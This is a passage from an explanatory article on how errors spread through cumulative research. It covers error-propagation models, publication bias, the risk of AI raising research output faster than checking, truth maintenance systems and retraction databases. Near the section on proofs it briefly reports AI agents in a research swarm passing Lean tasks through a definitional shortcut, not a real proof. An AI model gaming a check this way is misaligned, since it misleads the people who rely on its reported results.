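The chance in step 4 comes from the weights. A has one result built on it, so its weight is 2. B has two, so its weight is 3. C and D each have weight 1. The total is 7, so the chance of choosing C is 1/7.

The check in step 4 runs from E through C and B to A, and the researchers mark all four as false. D also rests on B, but the check did not follow that branch, so people still believe D, and F builds on it. The same thing happens when a journal retracts a paper and nobody traces the papers that cite it. In step 6 another check runs from G through F and D to B, and the error dies out.

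With a checking depth of two, neither check would have found anything. The check from E would have stopped at B and the check from G at D, and both B and D looked sound. People would still believe all seven results.

### When a single error dies out

For one false starting result, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove three things:

- If p is at least 6/7 and k is at least 5, the error is certain to die out.
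- If p is at most 1/4, the error has some chance of surviving forever, even if checks go all the way back to the start.
- If k is 2, the error has some chance of surviving forever for any p below 1.

With p = 1/4, the first follow-up exposes the error a quarter of the time. But a literature contains many primary errors, and some will survive by chance.

Frequent, fairly deep checks can work better than rare, very deep ones. If 6/7 of new results trigger a check that goes five steps back, the error dies out with about 4.3 steps of checking per new result. If a quarter of them trigger a check that goes twenty steps back, the error may survive, even though this takes 5 steps per new result. The thresholds are shares of new results, so the number of checks has to grow as fast as the number of results.

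Nobody knows what happens when p is between 1/4 and 6/7 and checks are deep, or whether a depth of three or four can be enough. Most research fields probably have a p in that range or below it.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also show that a surviving error need not dominate. If checks are deep enough, the largest connected group of believed false results in a tree of t results grows no faster than about t^0.55. With p = 1/6, however, the proof needs a depth of at least 38. Its constants also make the limit larger than the entire tree until the tree has more than 10¹⁷ results, which is far more than all the papers ever published.

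In the full model, new primary errors keep appearing, but frequent checks still make false results rare. Suppose 10% of new results contain a primary error, 90% trigger a check, and each check goes back five steps. On average there will then be fewer than 1.1 false results that are still believed for every 100 true ones. That is close to the 1% of new results that contain a primary error and go unchecked when they appear, so researchers catch most errors before much work depends on them.

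### Where the thresholds come from

The proof that errors die out gives every believed false result a score and shows that the total score falls on average. A result's score is its weight, doubled for every step between it and the top of its piece. A piece is a connected group of believed results, such as D and F after step 5.

After step 3 in the example, A scores 2, B scores 3 × 2 = 6, and C and D score 4 each, for a total of 16. If E had joined C without a check, C's score would have doubled to 8 and E would have added another 8, bringing the total to 28. Instead, the check left D alone at the top of its own piece, with a score of 1.

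In general, let S be a piece's total score and W its total weight. An unchecked addition raises the score by 3S/W on average. A check that reaches the top of the piece brings every surviving result at least one step closer to a top, so it at least halves the score. In a piece with k or more results, the results close enough to the top for this to happen have a combined weight of at least 2k − 3. The chance of such a check is therefore at least p(2k − 3)/W, and the average change in the score is at most

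(S/W) × (3 − p(2k − 3)/2)

With k = 5, the average change in the score is zero or negative when 7p is at least 6, so the threshold is p = 6/7. Smaller pieces need a separate calculation, which gives the same threshold. A score that cannot go below zero and does not rise on average must eventually settle. Each addition changes the score by at least 1 while any false result is still believed, so it can settle only at zero.

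With k = 4 the same formula would require p to be at least 6/5, which is impossible, so the argument doesn't cover that depth. Errors may still die out there, and a different score might settle whether they do.

The proof of survival uses the total number of pieces and leaves, where a leaf is a result that nobody has built on yet. More than half of new results build on one that already has something built on it, and each of these adds a leaf if there is no check. A check follows a single path and leaves the side branches alone, so however deep it goes, it can remove at most one leaf and the top of one piece. The average change in the total is therefore more than 1/2 − 2p, which is positive when p is below 1/4.

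With a depth of two, an error can survive because later work tends to build on results too far from it for a check to reach. Suppose researchers have marked a result as false but still believe the one result, R, that builds on it. Only somebody who builds directly on R and checks can expose R, since checks from further down stop short of the marked result. As the work below R grows, the chance that the next addition builds directly on R falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of additions so far. Direct additions to R are then so rare that the average size of the piece, meaning R and everything built on it, is infinite when the next one arrives. Exposing R breaks the piece into many smaller ones, some of them in the same position that R was in.

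### Errors in the proofs

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues thank Anna Brandenberger and Peter Gács for finding mistakes in an earlier version of their paper, and Luke Podwojski and Serte Donderwinkel for finding and correcting several more in the proofs.

The paper still seems to contain a small mistake in its threshold for very deep checks. It states that errors die out in the full model if p is above (6 − 4ε)/(7 − 5ε), but the inequality it derives this from gives (6 − 2ε)/(7 − 3ε). If half of all new results contain a primary error, the threshold is about 91%, not 89%. This doesn't affect the theorem, which claims only that some threshold exists.

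A mistake in the original theorem carried over into another paper. *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) cites the theorem as proving that errors die out with p = 6/7 and a depth of four, a case the current version no longer covers. The paper uses this case only to illustrate that the product of p and k is a poor guide to how well checks work, and the illustration holds if the depth is changed to five.

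### Several sources and imperfect checks

Most research builds on more than one earlier result, and the main purpose of the 2024 paper is to model this. It also covers many ways of choosing those results, from giving each an equal chance to favouring popular ones. In this model, a result is false if any of the results behind it contains a primary error. Brandenberger and colleagues prove that frequent, deep checks still eliminate errors.

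Shallow checks can be enough when each result has several sources. If every new result builds on four others and researchers check each of the four links with probability 0.875, checking two steps back is enough for a single starting error to die out. More links provide more routes back to the error, but they also mean much more work. A full check two steps back from a result with four sources covers up to 4 + 16 = 20 earlier results, and for a paper with 30 references it could cover 930.

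Brandenberger and colleagues show that when checks can miss errors, whether errors survive depends on p, the probability that a new result triggers a check, multiplied by the probability that the check recognises the error. The *BMJ* trial of peer reviewers gives a rough estimate of the second probability, as its reviewers found about 30% of the major errors planted in the test papers. If real checks did no better, the product would be about 0.3 even if every new result triggered a check. If only 80% did, it would be 0.24, which is low enough for errors to survive. The calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of recognising the error. A flaw that all checkers tend to miss, like the one in Voevodsky's motivic lemma, can last much longer.

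Brandenberger and colleagues also found a simple condition for survival, which is that p is smaller than ε. The argument counts the false results at the top of a piece. An unchecked primary error adds one, which happens with probability ε(1 − p). A check by researchers whose own result is sound removes at most one, with probability p(1 − ε). The difference is

ε(1 − p) − p(1 − ε) = ε − p

so the count grows on average whenever new errors are more common than checks. If half of a field's new results were wrong, checking fewer than half of them could not be relied on to eliminate errors, however deep the checks went.

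If researchers favor popular results so strongly that a result's weight grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of results built on it, an error can survive any amount of checking short of checking everything. New work then concentrates on one popular result more than k steps below the error, which is too far back for any check to find. A milder version of this concentration occurred with the retracted omega-3 trial, where a single review article passed on most of the claims that later papers repeated.

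### Deliberate sabotage

In their 2024 paper, Brandenberger and colleagues also consider a saboteur who adds a small share of the results and decides what each one builds on and whether it is false. They claim that checks still eliminate every error if this share is small enough.

This claim looks doubtful. If the saboteur always adds a result to the end of the longest chain of false results, that chain gains a link in a fixed share of all steps. Checks can shorten it only from the top, by at most k links at a time, and only when somebody builds on one of the top few results. Those results attract a shrinking share of new work as the tree grows. A chain with a head start should therefore grow faster than checks can shorten it, even if the saboteur adds only one result in a thousand.

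The proof seems to miss this because it compares the saboteur's damage with the benefit of checks without accounting for how that benefit shrinks as the tree grows. The results without a saboteur are not affected, because they only require the average change to be negative, whatever its size.

### How publication bias turns a false claim into a fact

In these models, a check either exposes an error or misses it, and never makes a false result look stronger. Real checks are often experiments, which can give false positives, and researchers may not publish those that fail.

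*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a single claim that researchers test repeatedly. Readers start with some degree of belief in the claim and update it after each published test by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They stop when they are nearly certain that the claim is true or that it is false. If they decide it is true, it becomes an accepted fact, which the paper calls "canonized". Readers know how often tests go wrong, but they do not allow for publication bias.

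In one of the paper's examples, readers start out giving a false claim a 10% chance of being true. A test of the claim comes out positive 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, so a positive result triples the odds readers give it (0.6/0.2) and a negative result halves them (0.4/0.8). Journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones.

| Negative results published | Share of published tests that are positive | Typical effect of one publication on readers' odds |
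| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 20% | × 0.72 |
| 40% | 38% | × 1.00 |
| 10% | 71% | × 1.80 |

If 10% of negative results are published, which is the paper's figure, a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact. After seven published tests, five positive and two negative, readers' confidence in the claim has risen from 10% to 87%. A reader who corrected for publication bias would give the claim a 2% chance of being true based on the same seven papers.

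With these error rates, journals have to publish about 40% of negative results before readers' belief in a false claim tends to fall. The required share is lower when tests are more reliable. It is about 9% if tests have a 5% false positive rate and detect a true effect 80% of the time.

Real publication rates may be close to that. Nissen and colleagues cite the study of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials (12.5%) were published as negative. That is slightly above the 9% needed, but another five negative trials were published as positive. If researchers treated tests of a false claim in the same way, about two thirds of the published tests would support it, and readers would come to believe it.

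Other fields publish even fewer negative findings. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* cites a survey of 1,915 articles on markers that might predict how a cancer will develop. Fewer than 1.5% reported purely negative data. In the example by Nissen and colleagues, about 6% of published tests would be negative even if the claim were true.

Nissen and colleagues suggest making negative results easier to publish as a claim nears acceptance, when they are most useful. Something like this eventually happened with ego depletion, when journals published the large preregistered tests regardless of outcome. But readers in the model treat every publication as equally informative, whereas real readers would probably trust one test with 3,500 participants more than dozens of small ones.

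The two kinds of model can be combined if the checking probability counts only checks whose results become public. If 95% of the laboratories that build on a false result test it but only one in ten of those reports the failure, the effective checking probability is 0.095, well below 1/4. This is roughly how Aβ∗56 stayed in review articles for years after many laboratories had failed to find it.

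### How far real research fits the assumptions

The cumulative knowledge process assumes that each result depends on every earlier result it links to. Most citations only give background, so applying the model to a citation network would greatly overestimate how far errors spread. The model makes more sense for a graph of actual dependencies, but nobody has mapped one for any large field.

The model also leaves out repairs and independent support. Any result that depends on an error counts as false permanently, whereas Voevodsky's weaker lemma rescued all the applications of his faulty one. The popularity rule captures the difference between ignored and influential errors reasonably well. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that an invalid finding matters little if people ignore it and a great deal if it becomes part of what a field takes for granted. In the cumulative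 knowledge process, too, an error that attracts no further work does no harm.

In the model, a result is checked only when new work builds on it. Some real errors came to light this way, including Roby's misquoted theorem, but the altered Aβ∗56 images, the DECREASE trials and Chang's structures came to light in other ways. Leaving those out makes the model too pessimistic. However, it also overestimates how often people check the results they build on, since few researchers look even two steps back through their references, let alone five.

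Finally, Brandenberger and colleagues assume that nobody builds on a result again once it has been marked as wrong, whereas Cor and Sood found that researchers often go on citing retracted papers without mentioning a problem. Brandenberger and colleagues do assume that news of an error reaches only the results on the path that somebody checked, because whoever finds a mistake has neither the time nor the means to contact everyone whose work relies on it, and no central agency does so.

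Some of those citations are background, but if even a few are dependent, the theorems on elimination no longer apply. Errors that researchers had already exposed would keep producing new false results, so no error would ever be gone for good. Frequent checks could still keep the new branches short. The number of false results people believed at any one time would then depend on p, k and how often researchers built on marked work, and neither paper calculates it.

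## What happens when research output grows faster than checking

AI may speed up the production of results much more than the checking of them, which could let more errors survive into later research. If both doubled in speed, scientists would catch the same errors at the same points in the research, in half the time. The two worked examples below use invented numbers to illustrate how much the gap could matter, and are not forecasts.

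### When the amount of checking stays fixed

Suppose a field produces 100 results a year and has time to check 90 of them, going five steps back each time. Output then doubles twice, to 400 results a year, but the field still has time for only 90 checks.

| Results per year | Checks per year | Checking probability | Fate of a single error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 0.90 | Certain to die out |
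| 200 | 90 | 0.45 | Unknown |
| 400 | 90 | 0.23 | Has some chance of surviving forever |

The last column uses the thresholds of 6/7 and 1/4 that Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved. The field has moved from the range where errors die out to the range where they can survive, even though nobody in it has become less careful. A real field would probably start with a lower checking rate, since few check close to 90% of what they build on.

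Shallower checks would not solve the problem. The field has time to trace results back a total of 450 steps a year. If researchers checked 90% of 400 results, they could go back an average of only 1.25 steps for each, and errors can survive even two-step checks unless every result is checked.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) applies the same rule to peer review. The share of claims that reviewers can check is their capacity divided by the total time needed to check every claim, up to a maximum of 1. The paper adjusts the time for how decisive a check is, so a ten-hour check that only half settles the matter counts as twenty hours. A proof that takes months to read can therefore be a better use of time than a quick simulation that settles very little.

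### When errors take years to surface

The second example follows the work built on one flawed result. Each result, including each dependent one, gains an average of 0.5 new dependents a year, and the error surfaces after five years. The flawed result then heads a family whose average size, counting the result itself, is e raised to the power of rate times lag:

| New dependents per result per year | Detection lag | Average family size |
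| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 years | e^2.5 ≈ 12 |
| 2 | 5 years | e^10 ≈ 22,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 years | e^5 ≈ 150 |
| 2 | 1.25 years | e^2.5 ≈ 12 |

If researchers build on earlier results four times as fast, errors do no extra damage as long as the checking lag also falls to a quarter. If the lag only halves, the number of later results that depend on an error is twelve times as large as before.

Faster output also puts dependent results further from the error. The average member of the family is 2.5 steps from the flawed result in the slow case (first row) and ten steps away in the fast case (second row). About 96% of the slow family is within five steps of the error, compared with 7% of the fast one. A check that traces five steps back would therefore usually miss the source in the fast family, even if researchers ran it on every new result.

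A real family would almost never reach 22,000, partly because most citations only give background. If a result gains 0.5 citations a year and only one in ten of them is dependent, the average family has 1.3 members at the slow speed and 2.7 at the fast one.

A field may also run out of things to find. If it has room for only 1,000 results and growth levels off near that limit, the fast family reaches about 960 results, which is far below 22,000 but nearly the whole field.

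Researchers also abandon lines of work. If they build on each result for only one year, a result gains an average of half a dependent at the slow speed, and its family never averages more than two results. At the fast speed it gains an average of two dependents, so the family keeps growing, though more slowly than in the table.

The example also assumes a fixed lag of five years, but heavier use might expose an error sooner. If an error surfaces after a certain number of people have used the result, faster research exposes it earlier and the family stays about the same size. This is plausible for a reaction that fails in every laboratory that tries it, but less plausible for an error that users do not notice, such as the one in Voevodsky's motivic lemma.

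### How much false evidence is in circulation

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, describe the same race from the side of false positives. Their term for the gap between how strong a result looks and how strong it really is is "phantom evidence". In their main numerical example, a reader assumes that a result this convincing would arise by luck once in a million tries. In fact the AI system produces one in every 50 tries when there is nothing to find, and the researcher has reported the best of 20 tries. The chance of a convincing false result is then

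1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

so the reader overestimates the strength of the evidence about 330,000 times.

To estimate how much of this builds up, they use Little's law, a rule from the study of queues. If 60 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop contains 30 customers on average. For research, the rule gives

false evidence in circulation ≈ flawed papers per year × false evidence per paper × average years until correction

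If AI doubles the number of flawed papers and raises the false evidence in each by half, the total false evidence triples, even if corrections arrive as fast as before. Kamitani and Shirakawa expect AI to increase both the number of flawed papers and the false evidence in each, while corrections take as long as before or longer. In their example, an AI-assisted researcher who tries ten analyses a day has an even chance of finding a convincing false positive within three and a half days. They assume that the research community takes about ten years to dispel the resulting false belief.

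The formula multiplies averages, so it leaves out any link between how misleading a paper is and how long it lasts. It also describes a steady flow of flawed papers. If their number doubles every 1.5 years and correction takes ten years on average, the amount in circulation today is only about 18% of what the formula gives for today's inflow. If the growth stopped, the amount would keep rising toward the formula's figure. The formula is most useful for showing that correcting papers sooner reduces the total as surely as publishing fewer flawed ones.

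### Why cheaper research could reduce what reviewers verify

So far the supply of checking has stayed constant, but it could also fall. The economist Achim (2026) shows this with a model of peer review in *The Verification Bottleneck*. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope (roughly, how ambitious it is) and uses that to decide how closely reviewers should examine it. Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect their reviewing to establish more knowledge.

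Scope helps an editor tell strong researchers from weak ones only while weak researchers find it hard to fake. Suppose that a weak researcher gains 10 points from the review an ambitious paper gets and 4 from the review a modest one gets. If writing an ambitious-looking paper takes effort worth 8 points, imitation leaves only 2, so the researcher submits the modest paper. If AI cuts that effort to 2 points, imitation leaves 8, so the researcher submits the ambitious-looking one. The editor could demand papers four times as ambitious to bring the effort back to 8 points, but reviewers would then have to check all the extra material. Achim proves that as writing gets easier, using scope to separate weak and strong researchers eventually takes more reviewer time than any fixed budget allows.

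The editor's best response is to give strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more, which makes strong papers less tempting to imitate. Reviewers then verify less per hour, so they offer fewer hours, and the journal verifies even less. Beyond some level of technology, making papers easier to produce no longer increases verified knowledge or reviewer time and may reduce both, even when the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could observe quality directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce either.

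This conclusion depends on the assumption that AI makes papers easier to write but not easier to review. When Achim relaxes it, better checking tools and more informative screening before review each raise both verified knowledge and reviewer time. Submission fees that rise with a paper's scope can also discourage imitation. Society may not be worse off overall even if verified knowledge falls, because researchers also save effort. Achim cites a finding that fits the mechanism, in which more sophisticated writing went with a lower chance of publication among manuscripts written with AI help, but a higher chance among those written without it.

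You et al. model how authors respond when checks become rare. A reviewer in the model either checks a paper properly or relies on superficial signs of quality. As proper checks become rarer, authors gain more from polishing those signs, and past a certain point an author who cares only about the score does best by putting no effort into being right.

They also give a formula for the correlation between papers' scores and their true value. If errors in superficial judgements are as large as the real differences between papers, the formula gives a correlation of 0.995 when reviewers check 90% of papers and 0.79 when they check 22.5%. The formula seems to contain a mistake, because it treats every score as a blend of checking and superficial judgement, although in the model each paper gets one or the other. With this corrected, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.75.

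### Measurements of output and checking

Achim reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and that submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. Submissions to arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, rose by 14.3%. For much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by only 4% to 6% a year. At 20% a year, output would quadruple in less than eight years. However, submissions overstate the number of new results because authors often send a rejected paper to another journal.

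Reviewers do not seem to be keeping up. Journals using one large submission system more than doubled their review invitations over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate produce about the same number of reviews, close to the fixed capacity in the first example.

Researchers who use AI also have to check its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among those who said AI saved them time, 46% reported spending over a quarter of the saved time checking its work. Most of the saved time may therefore be a real gain, but the scientists were estimating their own savings, and Google sells AI tools.

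Such estimates can also miss time that other people lose. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that some of the time AI appears to save is spent later by whoever finds its mistakes. In Lijo's model, if finding an existing mistake takes ten minutes on average and a worker trusts the AI four times as much as it deserves, the worker skips about 14 minutes of checking. The worker looks faster, but the extra mistakes that get through waste about 30 minutes, for a net loss of 16 minutes.

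*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a small study of three teams, found that all three struggled to absorb what their AI tools produced. Two teams described their mistake as having "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team stopped using AI to design its experiment, the stage where it could not have recovered from a wrong answer. The teams also lost time copying text between tools, so better software might have helped.

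Gusev and Bernal Neira had the same problem on a larger scale. They gave swarms of agents a topic, a folder of papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. The first results arrived within a day. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, which the two researchers expected to spend months reviewing. They point out that journals assume the author has already checked a paper before reviewers see it. In their experiment, nobody had checked most of the output. Their estimate of the review time is a rough guess, and the instruction to keep making progress made a backlog more likely.

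They also describe an AI screening of 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 possible solutions. People graded 200 of these and found 63 correct and 13 meaningful, so they graded about 15 solutions for each meaningful one.

Fraud is also growing faster than correction. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) summarises a study of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers to people who need publications. The study combined dozens of lists of suspected paper-mill products. The number of these papers published each year doubles every 1.5 years, while retractions and papers with comments on PubPeer double every three to four years, and all scientific papers every 15. If these trends lasted six years, suspected fraud would grow 16-fold and retractions about three- or four-fold. Richardson's team estimates that journals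 will eventually retract only about one in four of the suspected papers.

Part of the apparent growth could come from people looking harder. Richardson acknowledges that the lists are biased towards certain fields and periods and that there is no standard definition of a paper mill. The true number is even less certain, and the team estimates that there may be 100 times as many such papers as it has identified (New York Times, 2025). Paper mills also existed long before today's AI tools, so this growth is a warning about weak correction but does not measure the effect of AI.

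### Which checks can speed up

AI can speed up some kinds of checking far more than others.

| Kind of result | What an independent check needs | What AI can speed up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | A proof assistant and someone to compare the formal statement with the claim | Almost everything except the comparison |
| Code or calculation | The code, its inputs and computing time | Most of the work, if the authors share the materials |
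| Analysis of existing data | The raw data and a record of how the researchers cleaned it | The reanalysis, but not the collection of new data |
| Laboratory experiment | Materials, equipment and often living cells or animals | Planning and analysis |
| Clinical trial | Patients and months or years of follow-up | Planning, recruitment and analysis |

Proofs are the most favourable case for checking. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce the Navier-Stokes proof, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. People still have to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. In one 2026 research swarm that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. But this comparison takes much less time than reading a whole proof, so people can do it for far more results.

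Biological experiments are much harder to speed up. The mice in the Aβ∗56 study took months to develop memory problems, and software can't shorten that time. The lecanemab trial followed patients for 18 months to see how they fared over that period. Laboratories can run many such studies at once, but they need more animals, patients and staff to do so.

Suppose a replication takes twelve months, with four spent on planning and analysis and eight on waiting. Even if AI eliminated the four months, the replication would go only 1.5 times as fast. The same speedup would shorten the five-year lag in the second example to 3.3 years. If building were four times as fast, the family would then have about 790 members instead of 12.

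Building on a result also takes calendar time when it requires new trials or more mice, so the rate would not quadruple in a purely experimental field. The worst case is a result that is quick to build on but slow to check. While one laboratory spends a year trying to purify a protein, agents could write hundreds of reviews, computer models and drug proposals that assume the protein exists.

### Whether AI checkers can keep pace

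Optimists expect AI to increase checking capacity as well as output. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, a reply to the paper-mill study, argues that the machines that automate deceit can also help automate its detection, for instance by searching for implausible links between authors and editors. You et al. want AI to check evidence, including by running it, instead of predicting the scores human reviewers would give, which adds no checking even when the predictions are accurate.

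There is good evidence that AI is getting better at checking some kinds of work. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce published computational results. On its hardest tasks, the top score was 21% in 2024. A model from late 2025 scored 78%, and the maintainers now consider the benchmark solved.

The first worked example gives a rough idea of how good AI checkers would have to be. After output has doubled twice, people can check 22.5% of results. In the analysis of imperfect checks by Brandenberger and colleagues, what counts is the chance that a new result triggers a check that recognises the error. If people never miss an error and AI checks all the remaining results, the combined probability gets back to 6/7 when AI catches about 82% of errors:

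0.225 + 0.775 × 0.82 ≈ 0.86

That is far better than the *BMJ* reviewers' 30%, but within reach for calculations and code. The arithmetic assumes that AI checkers do not tend to make the same mistakes as one another or as the agents that did the work.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era*, doubts that better AI will be enough. Ma argues that filtering works only while the effort needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the community's capacity. Better models do not prevent paper mills from using worse ones, and anyone rewarded for the number of papers they publish has a reason to do so. This is a strong argument about fraud. Ma also argues that checking is harder to scale than writing because it has to happen paper by paper. This is less convincing, because writing does too. If checking a paper takes less computing time than producing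 it, whoever runs the checkers can keep up.

The time a person needs to check each item falls slowly as AI improves. In Lijo's model, checking time grows with the logarithm of the AI's error rate, so if a typical mistake takes ten minutes to find, halving the error rate saves about seven minutes per item. If the number of items doubles at the same time, total checking time still rises if each item previously took more than 14 minutes to check. Checking stops once the AI is reliable enough that looking for mistakes takes more effort than the mistakes would justify. Someone has to measure that reliability first, and for laboratory and clinical results, this requires the slow experiments.

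## Tracing and withdrawing results that depend on a retracted one

Once a researcher shows that a result is wrong, someone has to find every later result that depends on it and decide which ones still hold. Invalidation means marking a result as unsupported because someone has withdrawn something it depends on. Computer scientists have known how to automate invalidation since the 1970s, but the method needs a record of what each result depends on, and most research has no such record.

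### How a truth maintenance system works

Jon Doyle, then at MIT, described the basic method in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). His program stored the reasons for each of its beliefs. When an assumption turned out to be wrong, the program could identify which conclusions to withdraw without redoing all its reasoning.

To use the method for research, each claim needs a record with one or more sets of premises, where any one set is enough to justify the claim. When somebody withdraws a claim, the procedure has four steps:

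1. Mark the claim as withdrawn.
2. Follow the arrows of the dependency graph from that claim and suspend every claim they lead to, however far away.
3. Look for a suspended claim that has at least one set in which every premise stands, and restore it.
4. Repeat step 3 until no other claim qualifies.

We can use the imaginary hormone example again, this time with claims in place of papers. The table leaves out each study's own data, which nobody doubts in this example.

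| Claim | Sets of premises that would justify it |
| --- | --- |
| A. The blood test measures the hormone accurately | Accepted on published evidence |
| B. A different technique also measures it accurately | Accepted on published evidence |
| C. People low in the hormone sleep badly | {A} or {B} |
| D. A supplement helps people low in the hormone to sleep | {A} |
| E. Across three trials, the average benefit is large | {D} |
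| F. Clinics should test poor sleepers and treat those low in the hormone | {C, D} |

When a chemist shows that the blood test also reacts to a painkiller, A no longer holds, and step 2 suspends C, D, E and F. Step 3 restores C because a study with the other technique reached the same conclusion and B still holds. D stays suspended because every set of premises that supports it includes A. E and F need D, so they stay suspended too, even though F's other premise, C, has been restored.

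Suppose the chemist then shows that the test is accurate in people who have not taken the painkiller, and the trial's records show that none of its volunteers had taken it. D now has new premises, and repeating step 3 restores D, E and F without a new trial. Voevodsky repaired his motivic lemma in much the same way.

The program suspends C before restoring it because claims sometimes support one another in a circle. Suppose somebody had also recorded E as a reason to believe D. If the program suspended only claims with no intact set, D and E would each stay in place because of the other, although nothing outside the pair supported either. Suspending both at the start prevents this, because neither can then be used to restore the other.

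Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) traces each claim back to basic premises. C's sets are again {A} and {B}, and F's only set is {A}, which shows at once that C's second line of support does not help support F. Nobody has to follow the arrows after a withdrawal, but the lists of sets can become very long. A claim that needs ten others, each with two separate lines of support, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets.

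### Unsupported results and false ones

A truth maintenance system keeps a claim and its opposite as separate records, and both can lack support at the same time. Withdrawing the blood test removes the evidence that the supplement works but does not show that it fails. Similarly, the retraction of the 2006 paper removed support for its claims about Aβ∗56 but did not show that they were false. The beta-blocker recommendation, however, has evidence against it, because the remaining trials point towards more deaths.

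How much later work to suspend depends on why a journal retracted the paper. The Retraction Watch database has 111 codes for retraction reasons, according to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026). *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tallied the reasons for 12,651 retracted papers. The notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of them, a paper mill or manipulated peer review for 22%, image problems for 17%, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10% and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. One notice can give several reasons, so these categories can overlap.

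A program that treated all retractions alike would suspend a lot of sound work. A conclusion that depends on fabricated data has lost its support, but a plagiarised finding may still be sound. Duplicate publication does not invalidate the finding either, though a meta-analysis that included both copies has counted the same patients twice.

The published reason for a retraction can also be incomplete. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), guidance from the American standards body NISO, points out that a publisher may need a university's consent before mentioning a finding of misconduct. Without that consent, the notice may look as if nobody suspected misconduct.

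Misconduct can also undermine papers that never cite the retracted one, because every paper relies on the unstated premise that its authors reported their data honestly. If records listed that premise, withdrawing it for Joachim Boldt would suspend all the papers for which he was responsible, which is roughly what the University of Giessen eventually recommended. Withdrawing it for Sylvain Lesné would suspend his papers but not those that Karen Ashe wrote without him.

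### What journals and databases do now

In September 2023 Crossref, the organisation that registers permanent identifiers for scholarly publications, bought the Retraction Watch database and made it free to use. Crossref's records then listed 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch's listed 43,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). Publishers had never reported many of the retractions missing from Crossref. Retraction Watch checks each entry by hand and updates the data every working day, and Crossref now includes the entries in the service that other programs query. By June 2026 the database held more than 68,000 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*.

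The databases that researchers search often disagree about which papers journals have retracted. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (Schneider et al., 2023) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 publications that at least one database listed as retracted, all four listed only 1,593, or 3%.

That figure overstates the problem, because a database can't flag a paper it doesn't contain. A fairer measure is the 21% of publications that one source marked as retracted and another source covered but did not mark. Scopus failed to mark 32% of the flagged items it covered, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science. Some flags were also wrong. Of the 201 items that Schneider and colleagues examined by hand, 115 were retracted publications and 59 were retraction notices. *Analyzing the Consistency of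 Retraction Indexing* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024) later compared 11 databases, counting only the publications each one covered, and still found low agreement.

Flagging may be improving in some places. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports a check of OpenAlex, a free index of research, for 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex contained 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted. The check did not look for sound papers wrongly flagged as retracted. Still, 212 of the 397 were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction, so accurate flags had not stopped people from citing the papers.

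To make retractions easier to see, NISO recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED:" before the title of a retracted paper. The colon distinguishes the label from titles that use the word in another sense. NISO also recommends watermarking the file, linking the paper and the retraction notice to each other, and sending the change to databases in machine-readable form.

NISO recommends that, where "appropriate and feasible", publishers notify those responsible for papers that rely heavily on a retracted one, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data, of the retraction. Those people then decide what to do. All of NISO's recommendations are voluntary, and the document includes no method for finding these papers.

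These steps begin only after a journal acts. According to UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*, journals retract a paper almost 2.4 years after publication on average. The US National Academies want journals to finish most reviews within 12 weeks and to attach a warning to the paper if the question is still open by then. Like the suspension in step 2, the warning would tell readers not to rely on a result while it is under review. Lisa Rasmussen, a bioethicist, considers the deadlines reasonable under the best conditions but says that editors are already overloaded.

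### Warning the people who cited retracted work

Some reference managers, which store papers and format citations, now warn users about retractions. The free program Zotero checks its users' libraries against the Retraction Watch data. Inera's *Introducing enhanced retraction detection, including matching against the Retraction Watch database* (2023) describes a commercial tool that does the same for a manuscript's reference list. These alerts help people writing new papers but don't change papers already in print. They also cover only the works in the library or reference list, so a researcher who cites a review of a retracted trial, but not the trial itself, gets no warning.

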